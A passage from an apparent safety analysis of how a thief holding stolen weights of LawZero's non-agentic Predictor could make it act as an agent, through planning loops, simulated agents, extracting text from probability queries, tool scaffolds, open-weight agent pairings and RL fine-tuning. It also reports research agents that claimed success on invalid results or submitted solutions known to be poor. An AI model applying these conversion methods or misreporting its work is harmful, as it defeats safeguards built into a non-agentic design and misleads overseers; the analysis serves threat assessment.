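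Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, including the mouse and keyboard inputs. Hafner and colleagues trained the network further to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. They then froze most of it and used RL in simulated play to improve only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward. The agent never practised in the real game. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained with an earlier Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps, but those agents learned by playing the game itself. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks that people had written.

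A separate experiment tested how much of the data needs to include actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the actions for only part of the footage. They scored how closely its predictions matched real footage, with 0 percent for a model trained without actions and 100 percent for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85 percent on one measure of image similarity and 100 percent on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 percent. These figures cover only prediction. The agent that found diamonds had used the actions for all 2,541 hours.

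Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, turned a video predictor into a robot policy more directly. They trained a video generator with 14 billion parameters on about 500 hours of robot data to produce a video of the coming seconds together with the matching motor commands. Given an instruction, their system, DreamZero, predicts how the scene will develop as the robot carries it out and outputs the commands with that prediction, without comparing options. On new tasks and in new surroundings, it made more than twice as much progress on average as leading models that go straight from images and instructions to actions. It issues new commands about seven times a second, after engineering that made it 38 times faster. Adapting it to a different robot took only 30 minutes of recordings of that robot.

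*Action Images* (2026) represents the robot's commands as images, so the video model can produce them without a separate part for actions. Its results are strong when the system predicts a whole movement in advance, but the system does not yet run in a full loop that uses new observations to correct the movement.

All of these systems changed or extended the predictor before it could control anything, mainly because a model trained on plain video can't take actions as input or produce them as output. The amount of action data ranged from 30 minutes for a new robot, once DreamZero had learned on another, to 62 hours for V-JEPA 2-AC and thousands of hours for Dreamer 4. A thief with LawZero's Predictor might need no action data, because the Predictor is designed to answer interventional queries. That would depend on how well it answers them for actions other than releasing its own forecasts.

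### Where planning fails and what helps

The error limits above assume that the forecasts are good for every state and every action. Training usually makes them good only on average, and a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one that the model has overrated. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50 percent chance of success, and the model's estimates are off by about ten percentage points in either direction, at random. The highest estimate will typically be around 82 percent, but the plan behind it will still succeed only half the time. If one other plan had a 70 percent chance, it would usually lose to an overrated plan. A wider search makes this worse because it includes more plans that the model might overrate.

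Hafner and colleagues took precautions against a similar problem. Half of the clips they used to train the agent showed players completing one of the tasks. They did not train the world model's predictions on these clips at that stage, because a model trained mostly on successes makes optimistic forecasts. During practice, they also penalised the policy for moving too far from what human players do. Without such precautions, a thief's planning loop could produce plans that fail even though the predictor forecasts success.

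Forecasts are also unreliable for actions that the data never covered. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, in which the error also grows with the difference between the planned behaviour and the behaviour that produced the data. According to the survey, some researchers keep simulated sequences to fewer than ten steps because errors compound. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of their robot to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the recordings.

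Knowledge of actions can carry over to new surroundings, though. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model with inputs from only the ordinary Minecraft landscape, plus video without inputs from two very different-looking regions. In those regions, its predictions still got 76 and 80 percent of the way to those of a model trained with all the inputs. When they left out the video of one region, predictions there were poor. A Predictor trained on human records might similarly apply what it has learned about actions to situations that those records only describe. Plans that nobody has tried or described would be harder, and a thief may most want advice on these.

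Re-planning after every action gives errors about the current state less time to build up, because each new observation replaces a forecast that may have drifted. DreamZero limits these errors by replacing its predicted frames with real ones after each short burst of movement. But re-planning cannot undo an irreversible action, and if the model mispredicts an action's effect, the planner may choose that action again after it fails. Re-planning also does not help a planner that looks only a step or two ahead to accept a short-term setback for a later gain. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without intermediate photographs needs longer plans, for which errors accumulate and the number of options grows exponentially.

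Calibrated uncertainty helps the program avoid plans that look good only because of errors in the estimates. A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Given weak evidence about 1,000 similar plans, a calibrated Predictor would keep all its estimates near 50 percent instead of letting one reach 82 percent. The program could also determine when to gather information first by querying the Predictor for how its estimates would change after a possible observation. A Bayesian posterior has these properties by construction if its prior is sound, so they are part of what LawZero hopes to build.

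A thief who plans with the Predictor might get less reliable answers than an ordinary user. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will very rarely be confident where the posterior is not on the queries that normally arise in deployment. They accept that a trained Predictor may still be overconfident about some rare queries. A planner that compares 100,000 plans sends an unusual set of queries and acts on the most favourable answer, so it is more likely than an ordinary user to find those rare cases. Good calibration in the developer's tests would therefore not guarantee good calibration in a thief's planning loop. But a developer can't rely on these errors for protection, because a thief can compare fewer plans, avoid extreme ones and check the results as they come in.

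None of these repairs supplies the list of actions. The robot planner can draw random movements because each consists of only seven numbers, and similar movements lead to similar places. Plans in ordinary language can't be reduced to a few numbers this way, and changing one word can change the whole plan. The Predictor can estimate what would happen if someone emailed a supplier, but the loop will never evaluate that action unless it is on the list. A thief could write the options by hand, which works for a narrow task but soon becomes tedious for a broad one. The Explainer, if the thief has it too, can generate statements, but it was trained to explain things, not to come up with actions. Whatever the source, the loop can do no better than the best option on the list. If no option has more than a 10 percent chance of success, the thief's chance can't exceed 10 percent, even with perfect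 forecasts.

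## Acting by predicting what an agent would do

A planning loop needs a list of options. A thief can avoid needing that list by asking the Predictor what a capable person would do next, and then doing it. A system that works this way is called a simulated agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves. Playing the predicted moves on a real board turns the model into a chess player, although it only learned to predict.

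The thief doesn't have to write down any utilities either, because the description of a person implies a goal. If the thief asks what a dispatcher at a courier firm would do, the predicted actions will be ones that get parcels delivered. To pursue a different goal, the thief describes a different person.

### Getting actions from a model that scores statements

Contextualization does not prevent someone from using the Predictor to simulate an agent, because the Predictor still has to forecast how the people in its data behave. Most users want to know whether a claim is true, but simulating an agent requires predicting what somebody would say. Bengio and colleagues note that queries about communication acts reveal this. For example, "The dispatcher's reply began with the word 'take'" describes an event, so the Predictor can estimate its probability as honestly as it estimates the chance of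 rain.

The Predictor returns a number instead of the reply, so a thief would have to rebuild a text generator from its scores. With 100,000 possible words and ten queries a second, scoring them one at a time would take nearly three hours per word. Asking about many words at once is much faster, and Bengio and colleagues' query language allows this because it can combine statements with "and" and "not". A program could ask how likely the next word is to be in the first half of the dictionary, choose a half at random in proportion to the answer, and repeat the process on that half until one word is left. Seventeen queries are enough to pick one word from 100,000, so a 50-word instruction would take 850 queries, or 85 seconds.

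This is slow compared with a language model, but fast enough for an agent that acts every few minutes. The method requires the answers to be consistent with each other, and nobody has tried it on a trained Predictor. If only a few actions are possible, as in a chess position, the program can score them all.

### Auto-suggestive delusion

A model can predict experts perfectly and still perform badly when a program acts on its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one reason with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is. The expert always opens the box with the prize, so the model correctly learns to predict a prize after every choice in these records.

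Now suppose a program that doesn't know where the prize is uses the model to play. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, and the program picks one at random. Once that choice is in the record, the model predicts a prize with certainty, as it would if the expert had made the choice, although the real chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model treats an action it generated as evidence that the player knew where the prize was.

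The error comes from one term in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. When an expert who knows θ acts, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

When the program acts without knowing θ, its choice carries no information about θ, so the middle term has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the program pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. Under the first rule, the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 percent, because the pull is counted as evidence for arm 3 and outweighs the evidence from the loss. Under the second rule, it falls to about 8 percent.

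They ran each rule three times, for 20 rounds per run. With the first rule, the program settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled that arm 19 times, although it paid out only five times. With the second rule, the program tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs. Three runs per rule are only an illustration, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

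Language models are open to the same error when they write text. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model may continue as if the writer had known the answer. They also describe a trader who trades on private information and always makes a profit. A simulation of the trader without that information would buy or sell at random but still predict a profit every time.

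More recordings of experts do not solve the problem, however large the model. To learn the second rule, the model needs examples of what the expert would do after the model's own actions, but recordings only contain what followed the expert's actions. The problem is small, though, when the program can observe nearly everything the expert relied on. For example, a simulated chess player sees the whole board, so it has much less to misread than a simulated trader.

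The Predictor may be easier to correct than a language model, because its query format has a marker for interventions. Bengio and colleagues require that marking a released answer as an intervention change only the Predictor's forecasts of the future, not its estimates of the past. The second rule needs the same property. A thief's program could mark each action it took itself as an intervention, provided that the marker also works for actions other than releasing answers. The simulated trader would then correctly estimate that it has an even chance of a profit, but would still lack the private information. It could catch up with the real trader only by learning from results, as the program did with the slot machine.

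### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues identified another failure involving the agent's future actions. Suppose a project succeeds only if whoever attempts it gets five later moves right, while a safe alternative works half the time. If the people in the records get each move right 80 percent of the time, they would succeed in 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of cases, so the safe option is better for them. A system that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would succeed in 95 percent of cases, so it should choose the project. The break-even point is about 87 percent per move.

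A simulated agent may choose the safe option even if it would have made the later moves almost perfectly, because the model's forecast reflects how the people in its data would have continued, and most of them would have made a mistake. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A program that samples its first move from the model's prediction of what a winning player does will therefore start with a heart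 two times in three. If it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds. Overall it wins 67 percent of its games, compared with 37.5 percent for the random players and 100 percent for the best strategy.

A thief can get around this without retraining. The query could describe a player who almost never makes mistakes, if the data contain enough such players for the Predictor to forecast them. The program could also query complete plans, such as "How likely is a win after three diamonds?", which gives 100 percent.
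"How likely is a win after a diamond?" gives a misleading 25 percent if the prediction is based on a typical player finishing the game. Any planning loop that looks only one action ahead has this problem, and querying complete plans solves it.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues argue that both failures can be resolved by letting the simulated agent act, recording what happens, and fine-tuning the model on the records. This can resolve auto-suggestive delusion because the new records contain actions by an agent that lacked the hidden information, along with their real results, so the model learns how often such actions succeed.

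They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five were reset at random each time. A small network was first trained on games by players who knew the whole code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. They measured delusion as the gap between the network's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability, using KL divergence. This gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. A network that was certain of success when the real chance was one in four would score 1.39.

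Fine-tuning corrected the network's confidence much more than its play, raising the success rate only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others once tries six of the 32 possible combinations and would open the lock about 19 percent of the time. A network trained only on random play opened it in 0.05 percent of games, so nearly all of the skill came from predicting experts.

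For predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues prove a more general result. The procedure is to collect the agent's attempts, keep those that succeeded, retrain on them and repeat. If the original model gives every action some chance, the agent converges on a policy that is at least as good as any other. The proof covers tasks with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed length, and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. When there is only one decision to make, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

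π₀(a) · p(a)^k,

where π₀(a) is its original probability and p(a) is its chance of success. Actions that succeed more often gain ground each time. In the card game, each retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. After seven retrainings, the agent wins more than 99 percent of its games.

The experimental support is weaker. Douglas and colleagues trained a network of 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it for the moves of a winning player, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. But their measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. The theory only guarantees a fall in the long run, so this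 doesn't contradict it, but the experiment can't show that the network played better because it became more coherent. All of these tests used small networks and simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to future work.

They also suggest that developers could deliberately preserve such failures by choosing training data that make simulated agents misjudge what they can influence. This might limit users who only have access through an interface. A thief with the weights could undo it by retraining, which at this point amounts to training on reward. The thief might not need to change the weights, because the program could add the results of its earlier attempts to each query, and a Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior should treat them as evidence of how well the program performs. No published experiment has tested this.

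### Predicting an agent in a new situation

The people in the records may never have faced the thief's problem, and their past behaviour is only a limited guide to what they would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) covers the case of an observer who has seen an agent's decisions and their results in one setting and wants to predict its choice in another. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks whatever is best according to its own model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of its decisions in the original setting.

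In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and 40 percent of its patients have a certain blood pressure reading. It then moves to patients who all have that reading because of a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment B helps 80 percent of the new patients and A helps 20 percent, so the AI would choose B. In the other, B helps 40 percent and A helps 80 percent, so it would choose A. No amount of further observation in the old setting would show which model the AI has.

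Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment A only if

P_B(reading and recovery) + P_A(reading and no recovery) > 1,

where P_B and P_A are the frequencies under each treatment in the original setting. The actual sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed 0.4, the share of patients with the reading, so no pattern of recoveries could have met the condition. The new situation must have been common in the old data before behaviour alone can settle anything.

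Observing the agent in several settings narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about its setting has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. These results apply to any predictor that relies only on behaviour, even an ideal one. The Predictor would also have records of people explaining their reasons and other evidence about the world, such as drug trials. A thief also doesn't need to know what a particular expert would choose, only what would work. But if the Predictor has no other evidence about the second drug, switching to a planning loop won't help, because the two world models also differ on which treatment is better.

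### How capable the simulated agent would be

Nobody has measured how well a simulated agent built on an unchanged Predictor would perform. If the arguments above are right, it could approach the skill of the people in the records on tasks where it can see what they saw, many competent examples exist, and results come back quickly. It would do worse on tasks that depend on private information or unfamiliar conditions. It would also have trouble exceeding human skill, because the Predictor would have no examples of an agent that does.

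A thief could get further by combining this method with a planning loop. The simulated agent would suggest actions, and the loop would choose among them. If an expert would think of the best action 30 percent of the time, ten independent samples would include it 97 percent of the time. At the speeds assumed earlier, generating ten 50-word suggestions would take about 14 minutes. If the loop could then identify the best suggestion, the combined system would choose better than the expert it imitates. An evaluator who tests the two methods only separately could therefore underestimate what a thief could do with the unchanged weights.

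## Adding tools, memory and an existing agent

Planning loops and simulated agents choose actions, but something still has to carry the actions out and report the results. A tool scaffold does this with ordinary code. If a shop wanted an AI system to fix a fault in its website, the scaffold would supply:

- Actions: a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test, and the code that executes whichever one the model selects.
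- Observations: the output of each tool, which the scaffold adds to the next query.
- Memory: a record of earlier steps, with notes or summaries once the record is too long for the model to read at once.
- Decomposition: a division of the task into smaller ones, such as reproducing the fault, finding its cause and changing the code.
- Retries: another attempt when a step fails.

Detecting failures and retrying can make a fairly reliable model much more reliable. Suppose a task has ten parts and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, so it completes the whole task 35 percent of the time. If the scaffold detects every failure and allows one retry with the same chance of success, each part succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task 90 percent. But something has to recognise the failures, and the retry needs a real chance of working. A model that can't work out why a website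 fails won't succeed just because a program prompts it again. The scaffold also can't supply the judgement needed to read an error message correctly or abandon a bad plan.

With the Predictor, the scaffold would also have to put each observation into LawZero's format of facts and communication acts. Getting commands out is slower because choosing each word takes 17 queries. That is practical for a short command, but at ten queries a second, a 1,000-word program would take about 28 minutes, before any corrections. The Predictor is better suited to checking results. After each step, the scaffold could query it for the probability that the fault is gone, given the test output, and retry if that probability is too low.

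### How much the scaffold matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives GPT-6 Astra a best score of 62.7 percent in one harness (a scaffold used for testing) and 99.9 percent in another.

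The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long histories instead of leaving the model to manage them. The two harnesses got their best scores at different reasoning settings, but Provider Adapter scored higher at every setting. At the highest setting, Standard scored 62.7 percent and Provider Adapter scored 98.6 percent. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. Provider Adapter's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for Standard's.

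OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra suggest the same thing.

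METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, compared two simple scaffolds with two commercial ones in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) and found that the choice made almost no difference. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions and others rate them. Triframe then executes only the top-rated action. Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, give the model far more elaborate instructions and to-do lists for long tasks.

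METR measured each system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. To check whether differences between scaffolds were due to chance, it randomly resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed the result. In one Claude Code run, the model followed a four-step plan, recognized only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

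The two tests' results differ largely because the tests varied different things. ARC Prize's harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work the model could still use. METR's scaffolds all provided a working loop and differed mainly in planning aids, instructions and tools. Forgetting is also unusually harmful in ARC-AGI-3, because the model can work out each game's rules only from what it has already seen, and repeating an experiment lowers the score. In software tasks, much of the progress is saved in files that the model can reread. METR's test was also small, with two models and one pair of scaffolds for each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

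A thief would therefore gain a lot from a basic scaffold that preserves information, and probably much less from refining it. An evaluator should distrust a low score from a scaffold that loses information.

The Predictor keeps no reasoning between queries. If it computed an exact Bayesian posterior, it would lose nothing by this, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness, because the posterior depends only on the observations and can be recomputed from them each time. A trained network does a limited amount of computation per query and may fail to repeat a long inference, so a thief's program would do better to store intermediate conclusions with their probabilities and include them in later queries. If the program deleted old observations, even an exact posterior would get worse.

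Some models can build part of the scaffold themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a third harness, the model wrote search programs and planners for each game. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. With the Predictor, the thief or another model would have to write such programs.

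### Whole research projects

Longer tasks depend more on memory and judgement. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far language models could take a research idea towards a finished paper with little scaffolding. Six modules running Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas and hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. They had tools to read, write and list files and search the internet. Claude Code, running two Claude models from 2025, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. A shared folder held the plans, code and results.

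Four machine-learning ideas reached the experimental stage. One failed during execution, two failed at evaluation, and one became a finished paper. The paper found that a plausible method for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards does not work well. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions.

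Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures. The models fell back on outdated software from their training data, even when the instructions specified something else. They drifted from the plan when it became difficult. In one project, which combined a learned world model with a search over future actions, training hit time limits after 1 percent of its steps, and the coding agent switched to a simpler method without the planned combination. The models also lost track of earlier work, inventing new settings instead of using the agreed ones and calling their own functions incorrectly. The first draft of the paper read like a list of experiments because the model had not gone back to the original idea.

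The remaining failures were errors of judgement. The models reported success when the results were clearly invalid, for example when a program had learned only from a placeholder reward. They lacked practical knowledge of the field, and in one case continued with a comparison even though the baseline performed 95 percent below its published level. They also designed weak experiments, including one that could not have finished within its limit of six hours on one graphics processor.

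Changes to the scaffold helped with memory. Trehan and Chopra added a fixed settings file and a log at the end of each session, but the growing number of files then became a problem. People still helped to choose the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and edited the paper. The study covered only four ideas and didn't test each remedy separately, so it can't show how common these failures are or which remedies work. Newer models may also have fewer of these failures.

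A good Predictor might have prevented some of the errors of judgement. Before the oversized experiment started, a program could have used the Predictor to estimate how likely it was to finish in six hours. Afterwards, the program could have used it to check whether the raw logs were consistent with a valid test. Trehan and Chopra suspect that the models' optimism comes from training that rewards them for pleasing people, and the Predictor would not have been trained that way. A thief could still use an agent to write the code.

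### Pairing the Predictor with an agent that already exists

Many open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can already use tools and write programs. A thief could let one of them propose and carry out actions while the Predictor forecasts the outcome of each action and ranks the options. The open-weight model would then supply the options that a planning loop needs and any text that the task requires.

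*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) uses this arrangement to test world models for language-model agents. The agent lists several possible actions in order of preference. A separate world model predicts what the agent would see after each one, and the agent scores the predictions. If a prediction is unusable, the agent takes its first choice. Nobody trains the agent. The program could skip the agent's scoring and get the probability of reaching the goal after each action directly from the Predictor.

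The forecasts are most valuable when trying something out is slow or expensive. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes a software-repair system in which a model predicts test reports for several candidate repairs, and only the repair with the best predicted report is actually tested. *MLE-World* (2026) does something similar for machine-learning experiments, with a rule for when to run the real experiment instead. Its training data include failed attempts, because a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most to the search. The Predictor's value as an adviser would similarly depend on how many failures its data include.

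Accurate forecasts do not help an agent that misuses them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models optional access to a simulator in two puzzle games, a navigation task and a robot task. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40 to 36 percent, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to 48. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every case and fell from 35 to 27 percent. Models often kept replanning without making progress. When Qian and colleagues required a simulation before every action, average performance on every task was lower than without the simulator.

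Advice in words has worked better, at least when something other than the agent decides when to ask for it. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash, which acted at a low reasoning setting, with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which advised at a high one. The adviser assessed the work so far and recommended next steps, but never acted. A small controller that had learned from successes and failures on other tasks decided when to consult the adviser, up to four times per task. Neither model needed further training.

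| Test | Acting model alone | With adviser | Adviser acting itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 44% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 81% |

The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks each, though Sowietzki and colleagues averaged three runs. On the software test, the system scored 28.0 percent instead of 48.0 when consultations came about as often but at random moments. When the agent system decided for itself when to ask for advice, it asked less than once every two tasks, usually late, and scored 29.3 percent. Even with the controller, 58 percent of the remaining failures on this test happened mainly because the acting model received relevant advice and did not follow it.

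Figures in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) suggest that the gain depends on how much stronger the adviser is than the model it advises. The small model Haiku scored 19.7 percent alone on a test of finding information online, and 41.2 percent with advice from the much larger Opus. The mid-sized Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points from the same adviser on a software test. The tests and settings differed, which could explain part of the gap. Haiku with its adviser also scored 29 percent lower than Sonnet alone, so a thief might sometimes gain more from downloading a better agent than from adding an adviser to a weak one.

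These advisers could write a diagnosis or a new plan, whereas the Predictor can only evaluate what the agent proposes. But a thief's program can avoid the other problems by choosing the action itself. At every important step, it would request several options from the agent, query the Predictor about each, and instruct the agent to carry out the best one. The agent could not skip the consultation or misread the forecast, though it could still carry out the chosen action badly. Nobody has tested this with a trained Predictor, so the figures for language-model advisers are only a rough guide.

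### What the Predictor adds to a downloadable agent

Someone who can download an agent doesn't need to steal a predictor to get agency. The theft matters to the extent that the agent and the predictor together can do things the agent can't do alone.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many tests into one capability score. For each day, it found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than the best open model available that day. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's.

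The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an online post, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

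If a stolen Predictor were about as capable as the best closed models, it would be between four months and perhaps a year ahead of a downloaded agent in general capability. The thief would gain only part of that lead, because even the language-model advisers closed only 44 to 81 percent of the gap. A less capable Predictor could add nothing. For example, a prototype no larger than the models in LawZero's published experiments might contain less knowledge than the agent it was supposed to advise.

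This comparison could also underestimate the Predictor, since general capability scores do not separately measure how well a model forecasts the consequences of actions. If LawZero's method works, the Predictor could be years ahead in calibration but ordinary in other respects. It might also have learned from data that the developers of open models lacked or chose to leave out. In either case, the thief could gain much more than one would expect from the average lag.

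The gain also depends on the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any error is fatal, and the Predictor prevents half of the agent's errors. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would go from completing 12 percent of such tasks to 36 percent. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would go only from 82 to 90 percent. Yet the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time would roughly double, from about 7 to 14 steps for the first agent and from 69 to 138 for the second. A Predictor that seems to add little to a strong agent on short tasks may therefore add a lot on long ones.

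The Predictor adds little where the agent can easily test its options. A programmer's agent can run a test suite on ten repairs in a few minutes, and the real results are better than any forecast. A company deciding where to build a factory can't try ten sites, and may wait years to learn whether it chose well. Good forecasts could replace the experience that neither the agent nor its owner can get in such a case, provided the agent can propose a good site and manage the work that follows.

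A thief can also keep the Predictor and switch to better agents as they appear. Newer agents may forecast better themselves, which would reduce what the Predictor adds, but they will also propose better options and carry them out more reliably. A Predictor that is of little use with the open agents available when it is stolen could become more useful later without any change to its weights.

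## Fine-tuning the predictor towards goals

Planning loops, simulated agents and tool scaffolds can all leave the stolen weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the network tends to produce useful actions and relies less on the code around it. Developers usually turn a base model into an agent by training it on recorded examples of agents at work, then using RL to make successful behaviour more likely.

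### Training on examples of action

Each training example records one task's instruction, the actions somebody took, and the result of each action. Training makes the predictor more likely to produce the recorded actions in the recorded situations. This is ordinary predictive training on different material. It teaches habits that an agent needs, such as writing a command in the right format, reading the result, and continuing until the task is finished.

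*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model trained by another company, Z.ai. The model has 106 billion parameters (individual weights). The first round of fine-tuning used about six million examples of reasoning, conversation and tool use. The second added about 165,000 examples of using tools and carrying out long tasks, including software repairs. Most of the data was already public, and an existing AI model had written much of it, so a thief would not have to pay people to write examples.

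A model that copies experts can learn to act as confidently as they do without having the information they had, as the slot-machine and padlock experiments showed. Experts also tend to leave out the checks and false starts that led to their answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that training on such solutions can stop a model from developing better ways to reason.

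### Rewarding outcomes

RL trains the model on its own attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely. If one attempt scores 1 and the rest score 0, the success is 0.94 above the average and each failure is 0.06 below it. If all 16 fail, they are all average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

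Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, to prevent the outputs from drifting into text that scores well but makes little sense. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model responds to task x with output y, let r(y) be the reward for that output, and let b be the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the model π with the highest value of

average reward − b · KL(π, π₀),

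where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original's. The best possible solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/b). To see why, one can rewrite the quantity being maximised as b · ln Z − b · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

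The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out how training on examples can lead to the same solution if each example is weighted in proportion to exp(r/b). So the two stages are more alike than they seem, because training on successful examples already favours whatever led to success. RL adds fresh attempts by the model itself.

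For a task with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/b). With b = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148:

- A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 99. They become 148 to 99, which is a success rate of about 60 percent.
- A model that succeeds once in a million tries rises to about 0.015 percent, or one success in 6,700 tries.

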